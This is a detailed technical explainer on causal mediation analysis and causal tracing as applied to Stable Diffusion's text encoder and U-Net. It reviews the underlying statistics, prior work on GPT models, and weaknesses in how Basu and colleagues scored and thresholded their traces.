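# Causal mediation analysis of the CLIP text encoder and the U-Net in Stable Diffusion

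## How a prompt becomes an image, and what causal mediation analysis measures

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. It comes from statistics, where the intermediate step might be a patient's use of a second medicine. Since 2020 researchers have applied it to neural networks, where the step is an internal component such as a neuron or a layer. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns a written prompt into a picture. They looked for the layers that carry a named object, style, colour or action from the prompt into the picture. They reported many such layers in the network that makes the image but only one in the text encoder.

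### From words to 77 vectors

Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version used for the main results, consists of three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A U-Net removes noise from a compressed image, guided by those vectors. A decoder expands the compressed image into pixels. The example prompt throughout is "a house in the style of van gogh".

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the eight words becomes one token. The tokenizer then adds a start marker and an end marker, and always pads the sequence to 77 tokens. With the start marker at position 1, "van" is at position 8 and "gogh" is at position 9. "Gogh" is the *last subject token*, the final token of the phrase that names the attribute of interest.

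Every token in the vocabulary has a learned vector of 768 numbers, its token embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The encoder adds a second learned vector for the position, and the sum enters the first of 12 blocks. Each block holds a self-attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so the encoder has 24 layers in all. Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total at that position, and this running total is the *residual stream*. With $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $h_i^{(l)}$ for the stream there after block $l$:

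$$h_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The attention output $a_i^{(l)}$ is the only term that brings in information from other positions. The layer computes a query vector for position $i$ and compares it with a key vector from each position that $i$ can attend to. These comparisons determine the weights of a sum over those positions' value vectors, and an output matrix transforms the sum before the layer adds it to the stream. The MLP output $m_i^{(l)}$ depends only on the stream at position $i$.

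The text encoder uses *causal attention*, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. ("Causal" here refers to the order of the tokens, not to causal analysis.) The vector at "house" therefore contains no information about "van gogh", which comes later in the prompt, in any block. Scrambling the embeddings of "van" and "gogh" leaves the outputs at the first seven positions unchanged, so any change must appear in the other 70, which hold the two name tokens, the end marker and the padding.

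The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It is built like a GPT language model, but OpenAI did not train it to predict the next word. *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, the model card from CompVis, the group that released the system, describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained, so the U-Net learned to use the encoder's vectors while the encoder did not change. The card, which is the better source for anyone rebuilding the experiment, gives the variant as CLIP ViT-L/14, whereas Basu and colleagues write "ViT-L/336px".

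Stable Diffusion keeps the outputs at all 77 positions instead of pooling them into one vector, so the U-Net receives 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers.

### From noise to a picture

The U-Net works on a *latent*, a compressed image that an autoencoder has learned to translate to and from pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. During training, the developers took the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mixed it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

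$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $a_t$ falls as the timestep $t$ rises, until $z_t$ is almost entirely noise. The U-Net receives $z_t$, the timestep and the caption's vectors $c$, and is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$ with the smallest squared error.

Generation runs this process backwards, starting from pure noise and taking a fixed number of steps, commonly about fifty. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise, and a sampling rule uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. Basu and colleagues used DDIM, which first solves the mixing equation for an estimate of the clean latent, $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon)/\sqrt{a_t}$, and then remixes that estimate with the predicted noise at the next, lower noise level. In its usual form DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise, prompt and settings give the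 same picture. An experimenter can therefore change one thing inside the model and attribute any difference in the picture to that change.

A single prediction per step tends to give images that follow the prompt only loosely. *Classifier-free guidance* strengthens the prompt's influence by running the U-Net twice on the same latent, once with the prompt's vectors and once with an empty prompt. If $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ are the two predictions, the one that goes into the sampling rule is

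$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_c + \alpha(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) = \epsilon_\varnothing + (1+\alpha)(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The tracing study uses the left-hand form. Most software uses the right-hand form and calls $1+\alpha$ the guidance scale. 10maurycy10's blog post *Just how does stable diffusion actually work?* puts the usual scale at around 6 to 8. The U-Net can make the empty-prompt prediction because CompVis withheld the text in 10% of cases when it trained v1.4 from v1.2 for another 225,000 steps.

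Guidance amplifies the effect of damaging the prompt. When the intact and damaged prompts are run on the same latent, their empty-prompt terms are identical and cancel, so the two guided predictions differ by the guidance scale times the difference between the raw predictions. At a scale of 7.5, guidance makes the effect of a small disturbance in the text vectors 7.5 times as large at the first step. The next step then starts from a different latent in each run, and the two runs drift further apart.

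After the last step, the decoder turns the final latent into a 512-by-512 image. By then the text encoder has run once for the prompt and once for the empty prompt, and the U-Net has run about a hundred times.

### The 70 layers of the U-Net

The U-Net passes the latent through a series of down-blocks that shrink the grid from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 positions, a mid-block at the smallest size, and up-blocks that restore the original size. Shortcut connections carry activations from the down-blocks to the up-blocks, so fine detail can bypass the smallest grid. Basu and colleagues list 70 layers as candidates for tracing, sorted below by the names in their list.

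| Part of the U-Net | ResNet | Self-attention | Cross-attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-blocks | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Mid-block | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Up-blocks | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 39 |
| Whole U-Net | 22 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 70 |

(The published list labels one ResNet layer in the first down-block "self-attention"; its name shows what it is, and the table counts it accordingly.)

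A ResNet layer uses convolutions to combine each grid position with its immediate neighbours. It also receives the timestep but has no direct access to the prompt. A self-attention layer lets every position use information from every other, which helps keep distant parts of the picture consistent. Cross-attention brings in the text. Its queries come from the image positions and its keys and values from the 77 prompt vectors, so each position receives its own weighted mixture of information from the prompt. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately, much as an MLP does in the text encoder.

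The prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention, but its information spreads to other layers. What one cross-attention layer adds to the image features passes to all the layers after it and, through the latent, to every layer at the next step. A ResNet layer deep in the up-blocks can therefore hold plenty of information about "van gogh" even though it receives no text vectors as input.

The first self-attention layer of the U-Net runs before any cross-attention. At the first denoising step, the latent is pure noise, so the layer's activation does not depend on the prompt. From the second step on, it depends on the prompt only through the changes earlier steps made to the latent. Basu and colleagues report that this layer is causal for style, and its position in the computation affects how that result can be interpreted.

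The list omits some parts of the network, including the convolutions that resize the grid between blocks. It also numbers a block's attention layers before its ResNet layers, although each ResNet layer runs before the attention layers paired with it. A layer's number therefore doesn't reliably show how early it runs.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method's definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a conference paper first published in 2001. In one of its examples, a drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a *mediator*, a variable on the path between cause and outcome.

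Let $x^*$ stand for no treatment and $x$ for treatment, $Y$ for recovery and $Z$ for aspirin intake. $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient would take if treated, and $Z_{x^*}$ the amount the same patient would take if untreated. Pearl's three quantities are averages over patients:

$$\mathrm{TE} = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$$
$$\mathrm{NDE} = E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

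The total effect (TE) compares treated patients with untreated ones and lets aspirin intake change in response to the drug. For the natural direct effect (NDE), each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect (NIE), no patient gets the drug, but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient's aspirin level is the one their own behaviour would produce. A "controlled" direct effect instead fixes one aspirin level for everybody. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no choice of fixed values can block the drug's direct path while leaving the path through aspirin open.

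It is tempting to suppose that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In linear systems they do. Elsewhere they need not, and a patient whom Pearl describes makes the point. She takes aspirin if and only if she receives the drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Assume also that aspirin alone does nothing for her. With treatment she recovers, without it she does not, so the total effect is 1. Give her the drug but hold aspirin at her untreated level of zero, and she stays ill: the direct effect is 0. Withhold the drug and give her the aspirin, and she stays ill again: the indirect effect is also 0. Pearl's general rule still holds,

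$$\mathrm{TE}(x, x^*) = \mathrm{NDE}(x, x^*) - \mathrm{NIE}(x^*, x)$$

but its last term is the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Start with the patient on both medicines, set her aspirin to what it would have been without the drug, and she loses her recovery, a change of −1. Aspirin is necessary for her recovery and not sufficient for it. An investigator who looked only at the ordinary indirect effect would conclude that aspirin had no part in the matter. Neural networks are far from linear, and the same thing can happen to a layer that works only together with others.

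### Neurons and attention heads as mediators

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models. Earlier studies often trained a small classifier to detect some property in a network's activations. Such a classifier can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Mediation analysis tests whether the network uses it by changing the activation and measuring how the output changes.

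Vig and colleagues' case study was gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so replacing "nurse" with "man" had a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept the nurse sentence and set that neuron to the value it takes in the man sentence. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at the value it takes in the nurse sentence.

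Natural effects are very hard to measure in patients because they depend on what the same person would have done both treated and untreated, and an ordinary trial observes only one of the two. A network can process the same sentence any number of times under any intervention, which is the main reason the method suits networks so well.

Vig and colleagues found the effects in only a few parts of the network. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, altering 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as altering all of them. The first six heads their search picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. When they tested single neurons on 2,873 sentences about professions, the neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. The two experiments used different sentences and different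 mediators, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that locating an effect requires specifying which kind of component to intervene on. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which the team called surprising in a non-linear model and which may not hold elsewhere.

### Causal tracing in GPT models

Basu and colleagues adapted *causal tracing* for images from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues used the method to find where a language model retrieves a fact, such as the city that follows "The Space Needle is in downtown". Causal tracing compares three runs of the model.

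1. In the **clean run** the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all its activations.
2. In the **corrupted run** the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), at three times the typical spread of embedding values. With the subject obscured, "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. The **restored run** repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, except that at one layer and one token the experimenter copies in the activation from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual.

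If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in these three runs, the total effect is $P - P_*$ and the indirect effect of the activation $h$ is $P_{*,h} - P_*$. These are Pearl's quantities, with the corrupted prompt as the reference state $x^*$, the clean prompt as $x$ and the copied activation as the mediator. Meng and colleagues also tried the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative, so they did not use it.

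"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last subject token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. This peak was a new finding. Activations in late layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. Restoring only MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

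A further experiment tested whether this effect depended on the MLPs. It restored an early activation as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the restored information could not pass through them. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher layers depended little on the MLPs. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way did not produce this pattern. This supports the view that early activations at the subject token matter because of what middle-layer MLPs compute from them.

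Meng and colleagues then proposed that these MLPs store facts about the subject, and tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a new fact into a single MLP matrix. On a standard set of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Researchers have since disputed whether a successful edit is any evidence of where a fact is stored. Others have used tracing and editing together on new architectures. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for example, applied ROME to a language model with no attention layers.

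Causal mediation analysis is harder to apply to an image generator than to a language model. An image has no next-word probability to measure, so the experimenter needs another way to score the output. There are also two networks to search, the text encoder and the U-Net, and the U-Net runs again at every denoising step. The method still uses the same clean, corrupted and restored runs. The experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of "van gogh", which removes the style from the image of the house, and then restores one clean activation at a time in either network to see whether the style returns. This test finds activations that are enough on their own to restore the style, but it can miss ones that the image needs but that only work in combination with others.

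## Running the trace: prompts, corruption, restoration and scoring

To trace an attribute, the experimenter writes prompts that name it, corrupts the words that name it, restores one clean activation at a time, and scores the resulting images. Choices at each step can affect which layers appear to matter.

### Probe prompts

Basu and colleagues generated their prompts from templates, pairing every item on one list with every item on another.

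| Attribute | Template | Lists | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A photo of (object) in (location) | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | A (object) in the style of (style) | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | A (colour) (object) | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | An (animal) (action) | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |
| Viewpoint | A (object) from the (viewpoint) | 24 objects, 4 viewpoints | 96 |
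| Count | A photo of (count) objects in a room | 24 objects, 4 counts | 96 |

The objects come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. The styles are those of six painters, plus "baroque". For the actions, the team asked ChatGPT which animals could eat, run, sit or sprint. The list of 24 objects contains "tv" twice, so the 168 object captions include only 161 different ones.

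The team excluded viewpoint and count because the unedited model often gets them wrong. Tracing needs a clean run that shows the attribute correctly. If the clean picture for "8 apples in a room" shows five apples, restoring activations from that run cannot produce eight. Individual prompts in the other four groups can fail in the same way. For example, "a toothbrush in the style of michelangelo" may produce an ordinary toothbrush. A replication should therefore generate the clean pictures first, keep only the captions whose attribute is visible, and report how many it dropped.

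The templates also fix the position of the attribute. Style and action captions end with it, so only the end marker and padding follow. But in "a red car", "car" comes after "red" and can attend to it, so information about the colour can also reach the U-Net through "car". Rewording some captions ("a car that is red") would show whether a result depends on the attribute or on its position in the caption.

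### Corrupting the prompt

In the caption "a house in the style of van gogh", the noise goes onto the embeddings of "van" and "gogh" before they enter the first block. If $S$ is the set of those two positions, the corrupted stream starts as

$$\tilde h_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x_i) + \eta_i + \mathrm{pos}(i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad i \in S$$

and all other positions start as usual.

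Basu and colleagues give no value for $\sigma$ in their paper or on their project page. The best place to look for it is probably the code they released with the proceedings version, in a repository named DiffQuickFix. If $\sigma$ is too small, the noise leaves some of the style in the corrupted picture and restoration has little left to recover, but if it is too large, the encoder has to process vectors unlike any from its training.

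Without the original noise value, an experimenter can start from the rule Meng and colleagues used for GPT, three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The deviation should be measured on CLIP's own vocabulary, because CLIP's embeddings can differ in scale from GPT's. A short sweep, say from one to five times the deviation, can then identify the smallest noise that removes the attribute from nearly every picture. The experimenter should draw the noise once for each caption and reuse it in every restored run. Otherwise, two layers could score differently only because their runs used different noise.

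Basu and colleagues also tried a harsher corruption on the U-Net. They restored one layer and replaced the vectors of the entire caption with Gaussian noise at every cross-attention layer after it. This prevents later layers from rebuilding much of the picture from "a house in the style of", which the standard trace leaves intact. They show only example images for this variant, without scores for the full set of prompts.

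### Noise compared with a real substitute

The experimenter can also replace "van gogh" with another painter instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two approaches in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. *Activation patching* means copying activations between runs, and causal tracing with noise is one form of it. Their alternative to noise was to replace the subject with a related one that has the same number of tokens, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

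They tested 145 such pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with substitution. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, substitution gave the sharper result.

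A second experiment suggests why the methods disagree. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. On 500 clean sentences, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally and attended to "John", which was now the correct name.

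Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that determine where the copying heads attend. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this raised the score to 1.04 after substitution but only to 0.49 after noise. They take this as tentative evidence that noise also disrupts the mechanism that would use the missing information.

Zhang and Nanda found that, under noise, a head in GPT-2's first attention layer seemed to harm the model's performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. They suspect that noise disrupts this head because the head reads the noised embeddings directly. Self-attn-0, the text encoder's first self-attention layer, also reads them directly, so tracing with noise may overstate or understate its importance. Zhang and Nanda tested only language models, but the text encoder has the same general design. Basu and colleagues used noise in all their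 traces, so their results do not show whether the single causal state would also appear if the prompt were corrupted by substitution.

Colour is the easiest attribute to test this way, by changing "a red car" to "a blue car". For styles, the experimenter needs a painter whose name has as many tokens as "van gogh", so that every later word keeps its position. Substitution also allows a more precise score. If $c$ is the original caption and $c'$ the substituted one, the picture $x$ gets

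$$D(x) = \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x, c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x, c')$$

This is the image counterpart of the *logit difference*, the gap between a language model's raw scores for two answers. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it cancels anything that raises both scores equally. A layer that only makes pictures look more like paintings would raise the scores for van Gogh and Monet about equally, so $D$ would hardly change.

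A substitution is a narrower test than noise. It shows where the model distinguishes van Gogh from Monet, but it can miss a layer that carries what the two painters have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying a range of corrupted prompts because different corruptions reveal different information.

### Restoring one layer

For the U-Net, let $\epsilon_\theta$ be the network in the clean run, $\epsilon_\theta^{\mathrm{corr}}$ the network in the corrupted run, and $[a_i]$ the activation of layer $a_i$. The restored run overwrites that one activation at every denoising step:

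$$\epsilon_\theta^{\mathrm{restored}}[a_i]: \quad \epsilon_\theta^{\mathrm{corr}}[a_i] = \epsilon_\theta[a_i], \qquad t = T, \ldots, 1$$

The equals sign here means "replace with". The copy covers the whole layer, at every position of the image grid.

This equation does not specify which latent produced the clean activation. The experimenter could save activations during the clean run, as its latent turns into a van Gogh picture. Alternatively, the experimenter could feed the clean prompt and the restored run's current latent to the U-Net at each step and copy the activation from there. The published results rule out the second procedure, at least for the U-Net's first self-attention layer. No cross-attention precedes that layer, so given the same latent, the clean prompt would produce the same activation, and copying it would change nothing. But restoring that layer brought back style, so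 the copied activations must have come from a different latent, presumably the clean run's. Restoring a U-Net layer can therefore bring back features of the developing clean picture as well as the influence of the prompt.

In Basu and colleagues' formula for classifier-free guidance, the predictions with the prompt and with the empty prompt both come from the restored network, which suggests that they overwrote the layer in both passes. Overwriting it in only the prompted pass creates an extra difference between the two predictions, which guidance then amplifies. Anyone replicating the method should state whether they overwrite the layer in one pass or both.

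For the text encoder, $v_\gamma$, the replacement has the same form:

$$v_\gamma^{\mathrm{restored}}[a_i]: \quad v_\gamma^{\mathrm{corr}}[a_i] = v_\gamma[a_i], \qquad \mathbf c' = v_\gamma^{\mathrm{restored}}[a_i](c)$$

In the text encoder, the copy covers one layer's output at one token, which is 768 numbers. It is made once per prompt, and the U-Net then uses the resulting vectors $\mathbf c'$ at every step. The intervention is therefore far smaller than in the U-Net, which affects any comparison between the two.

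Restoring self-attn-0 at "gogh" does not clean up everything at that position. In the notation for the residual stream, the value after the first block is

$$h_9^{(1)} = \tilde h_9^{(0)} + a_9^{(1)} + \tilde m_9^{(1)}$$

where only the attention output $a_9^{(1)}$ comes from the clean run. The noise on the embedding of "gogh" is still in $\tilde h_9^{(0)}$, the MLP receives a mixture of clean and noisy input, and the stream at "van" is still corrupted. Meng and colleagues got their largest effects by restoring the whole stream at a position, which is an easier test to pass. In the text encoder, restoring the whole stream at "gogh" after the last block would make the vector that the U-Net receives for that token exactly right.

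The full procedure generates 96 pictures per caption, with one from a clean run, one from a corrupted run, 70 from restored runs for the U-Net and 24 from restored runs for the text encoder at the last subject token. The 1,344 captions for objects, style, colour and action therefore need 129,024 pictures for a single seed. With 50 steps per picture and two U-Net passes per step, that is about 12.9 million passes. Tracing each additional token in the text encoder adds 24 pictures per caption.

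Restoring several neighbouring layers together would be an easier test to pass than restoring one. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, groups of three, five and ten MLP layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring the group may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, as Basu and colleagues did, but finding that only one layer passes by itself doesn't rule out that several others would pass as a group.

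Patching can also copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls this *noising*, which tests whether the activation is necessary for a behaviour. It calls the usual direction, from clean to corrupted, *denoising*, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. For "van gogh", noising would insert one corrupted activation into the clean run and check whether the style disappears. It needs the same number of pictures as restoration and would find some of the layers that restoration misses.

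### From pictures to an indirect effect

The score is CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the original caption. For a caption $c$, a restored picture $x^{\mathrm{restored}}(a_i)$ and a corrupted picture $x^{\mathrm{corr}}$, the version of the paper in the ICLR proceedings defines the effect of layer $a_i$ as

$$\mathrm{AIE} = \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{restored}}(a_i), c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{corr}}, c)$$

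AIE is the *average indirect effect* across captions. The preprint takes the absolute value of this difference instead. The two versions can give different answers about which layer matters most, as in these invented numbers for a corrupted picture that scores 0.22.

| Layer (invented) | Restored score | Signed effect | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brings the style back | 0.27 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
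| B, makes the picture worse | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

The absolute form ranks B above A, although restoring B moved the picture further from the caption. It also counts random variation as an effect. A layer that raises the score by 0.02 on half the captions and lowers it by 0.02 on the other half has an average signed effect of zero but an average absolute effect of 0.02. A replication should use the signed form.

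The discrepancy may not have affected the published results, because in both versions Basu and colleagues then use the restored score alone. They reason that the corrupted picture for a caption is the same for every layer, so subtracting its score would not change the ranking. This is correct for the signed form, even when scores are averaged over a fixed set of captions.

It does not hold when the experimenter compares scores with a fixed cut-off. Suppose that one caption scores 0.26 when corrupted and 0.27 when restored, while another goes from 0.18 to 0.25. With a cut-off at 0.26, the layer passes on the first caption, where it did almost nothing, and fails on the second, where it did a great deal. (These numbers are also invented.) High corrupted scores are likely to be common, because a picture of an empty kitchen already matches much of "a photo of a vase in the kitchen". Dividing the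 signed effect by the total effect solves this problem:

$$R(a_i) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{restored}}(a_i), c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{corr}}, c)}{\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{clean}}, c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{corr}}, c)}$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the layer recovered none of the lost score, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. Zhang and Nanda normalize their logit differences in the same way. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, but such captions are unsuitable for tracing anyway. Averaging the numerator and denominator over captions before dividing makes the ratio more stable.

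### The cut-off for a causal state

Basu and colleagues found that CLIPScore differed only slightly between restored pictures that were faithful to the caption and those that were not, so they used human judgments to set a cut-off for each attribute.

1. They chose 10 prompts for the attribute and generated a restored picture for each layer.
2. People marked each picture as faithful or unfaithful to its caption, in a simple notebook interface.
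3. The team kept only the layers that passed on all 10 prompts.
4. For each of these layers, they averaged CLIPScore over the 10 prompts.
5. The lowest of these averages became the cut-off for the full set of captions.

The procedure is strict at step 3 but lenient at step 5. Suppose three layers pass on all 10 prompts, with average scores of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.25. The cut-off is the lowest of these averages, 0.25. A fourth layer that people rejected on several prompts could still average 0.26, and it would count as causal when the team applies the cut-off to the full set.

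The cut-off also tends to be more lenient when more accepted layers reach step 5, because the minimum of many averages tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. Basu and colleagues do not make clear whether they set separate cut-offs for the U-Net and the text encoder. If they did, this would widen the contrast between the two. With one accepted layer in the text encoder, every other layer there would have to match that layer's average, while other layers in the U-Net would only have to match the weakest of several. A single cut-off for both networks would avoid this, as would a rule that does not depend on how many layers people accept.

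A placebo test would give a better cut-off. The experimenter repeats the corrupted run with new noise and copies activations from the second run into the first. These activations carry little or no information about van Gogh, so any layer that passes is a false positive. Setting the cut-off so that 5% of placebo copies pass gives a known false-positive rate. Even then, testing 70 U-Net layers for one attribute would produce 3.5 false causal states on average, compared with 1.2 for the text encoder's 24 layers.

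The human marks also need checking. Ten prompts per attribute is a small sample, and the paper reports neither the number of raters nor how often they agreed. Two people could mark the same pictures, without knowing which layer the experimenter restored, to measure how often they agree. They could then mark a random sample from the full set to estimate how often the cut-off is wrong.

### Problems with CLIPScore, and controls for them

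The score varies over a narrow range. In Basu and colleagues' editing experiments, removing the styles of 50 artists from the model lowered the average score against the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. They judged that edit successful, so a partly restored style would fall between these values. Two layers with almost the same score can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so reporting every layer's score with its uncertainty is more informative than listing passes and failures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* likewise warns against discrete and overly sharp metrics, and advises using several metrics, including at least one continuous one.

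CLIPScore also measures the match with the whole caption, so for "a house in the style of van gogh", a better house can raise the score without any change in style. Scoring the picture against "van gogh" alone reduces this problem, and using the difference $D$ between the scores for two captions reduces it further.

The scorer and the text encoder both come from CLIP, so they may share blind spots. If the scorer is also ViT-L/14, it embeds the caption with the same text encoder that is being tested. Basu and colleagues do not name the variant they used. If CLIP associates "van gogh" mainly with swirls of blue and yellow, the text encoder may convey only that to the U-Net, and the scorer will still rate the image as a full match for the style. An independent scorer would help. For objects, any detector trained on MS-COCO will work, because the probe objects come from its categories. Styles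 need a separately trained classifier or human judges.

Restoration can miss a layer that lowers the score, because the corrupted picture already scores near the bottom of the range. Zhang and Nanda had this problem when they measured probabilities. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the model less likely to give the right name, but substitution had already lowered that name's probability to 0.03, so restoring either head could lower it by 0.03 at most, and one of the two went undetected. A layer in Stable Diffusion that suppresses a style would be just as hard to find, because the corrupted picture has little of that style left to lose. Noising starts from the clean picture, which gives such a layer more room to show its effect.

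A layer may also restore a style with one seed for the picture's starting noise and fail with another, and the paper does not give the number of seeds. Using the same starting latent in the clean, corrupted and restored runs makes the comparison fair for that seed, but it does not show that the result is general. The trace should therefore repeat each caption with several seeds and several draws of embedding noise. The 560 style captions are also not independent samples, because they contain only seven styles. To estimate the uncertainty of a claim about style in general, the experimenter should resample whole styles instead of single captions, though seven styles are probably too few for a precise estimate.

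### Repeating the procedure with DreamReader

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that automates much of this work. Its localization workflow covers both the text encoder and the U-Net. The user specifies the layers, the type and strength of the intervention, and the denoising steps at which to apply it, and the toolkit ranks the layers by effect. It identifies layers by their path in the model's code, such as `unet.down_blocks`. Basu and colleagues' published list uses nearly the same names, so converting it for the toolkit should take little effort.

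DreamReader mainly improves record-keeping. It logs the model version, the dataset version, the random seeds and the full specification of each intervention. These records would have included the noise scale and the seeds, which are missing from the paper on Stable Diffusion. Besides CLIP similarity, the toolkit computes several other measures, including LPIPS and SSIM, which an experimenter can use to compare a restored picture directly with the clean one, without a caption. A high resemblance doesn't prove that the attribute came back, though, since the two pictures may only share a layout.

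In their case studies, Prakash and colleagues transferred activations between two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a small intervention that adds glasses to people in pictures from SDXL-Turbo, a newer model. They did not repeat Basu and colleagues' trace. The user still has to supply the probe captions, choose the noise and set a cut-off.

The spectacles experiment also shows that a score computed by software still depends on the choice of caption. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", Prakash and colleagues judged that intervening in the up-blocks worked best, but the resulting picture had the lowest CLIP score of the four they list for the prompt, 0.2464 compared with 0.3205 for the original. The score was low because they computed it against a caption that does not mention spectacles.

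## What restoration recovers in the U-Net and in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues traced Stable Diffusion v1.4 and found that the causal layers in the U-Net differed between attributes, but objects, style, colour and action all shared a single causal layer in the text encoder.

### Causal layers in the U-Net

Causal layers occur in the down-blocks, the mid-block and the up-blocks. Basu and colleagues report that they are densest in the up-blocks, but do not give the number of causal layers for any attribute or explain whether "density" means a count or a share of the layers in each block. The distinction matters because the up-blocks contain 39 of the 70 layers, so about 56% of causal layers would fall there if they were scattered at random.

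For each attribute, the paper shows sample images for one layer that passes and one that fails. It numbers blocks and layers from zero, so down-1-resnet-1 is the second ResNet layer of the second down-block. The table also gives the size of the grid each layer works on.

| Attribute | Sample caption | Layer that restores the attribute | Layer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Airplane in the style of Van Gogh | First self-attention layer of the U-Net (64 × 64) | Second cross-attention layer of the third down-block (16 × 16) |
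| Objects | A photo of a vase in the kitchen | down-1-resnet-1 (32 × 32) | First cross-attention layer of the U-Net (64 × 64) |
| Action | A photo of a dog running | Mid-block cross-attention (8 × 8) | Second cross-attention layer of the third down-block (16 × 16) |
| Colour | A black bag | First feed-forward layer of the second down-block (32 × 32) | Mid-block feed-forward layer (8 × 8) |

The paper names no example layer from the up-blocks, where it reports the most causal layers.

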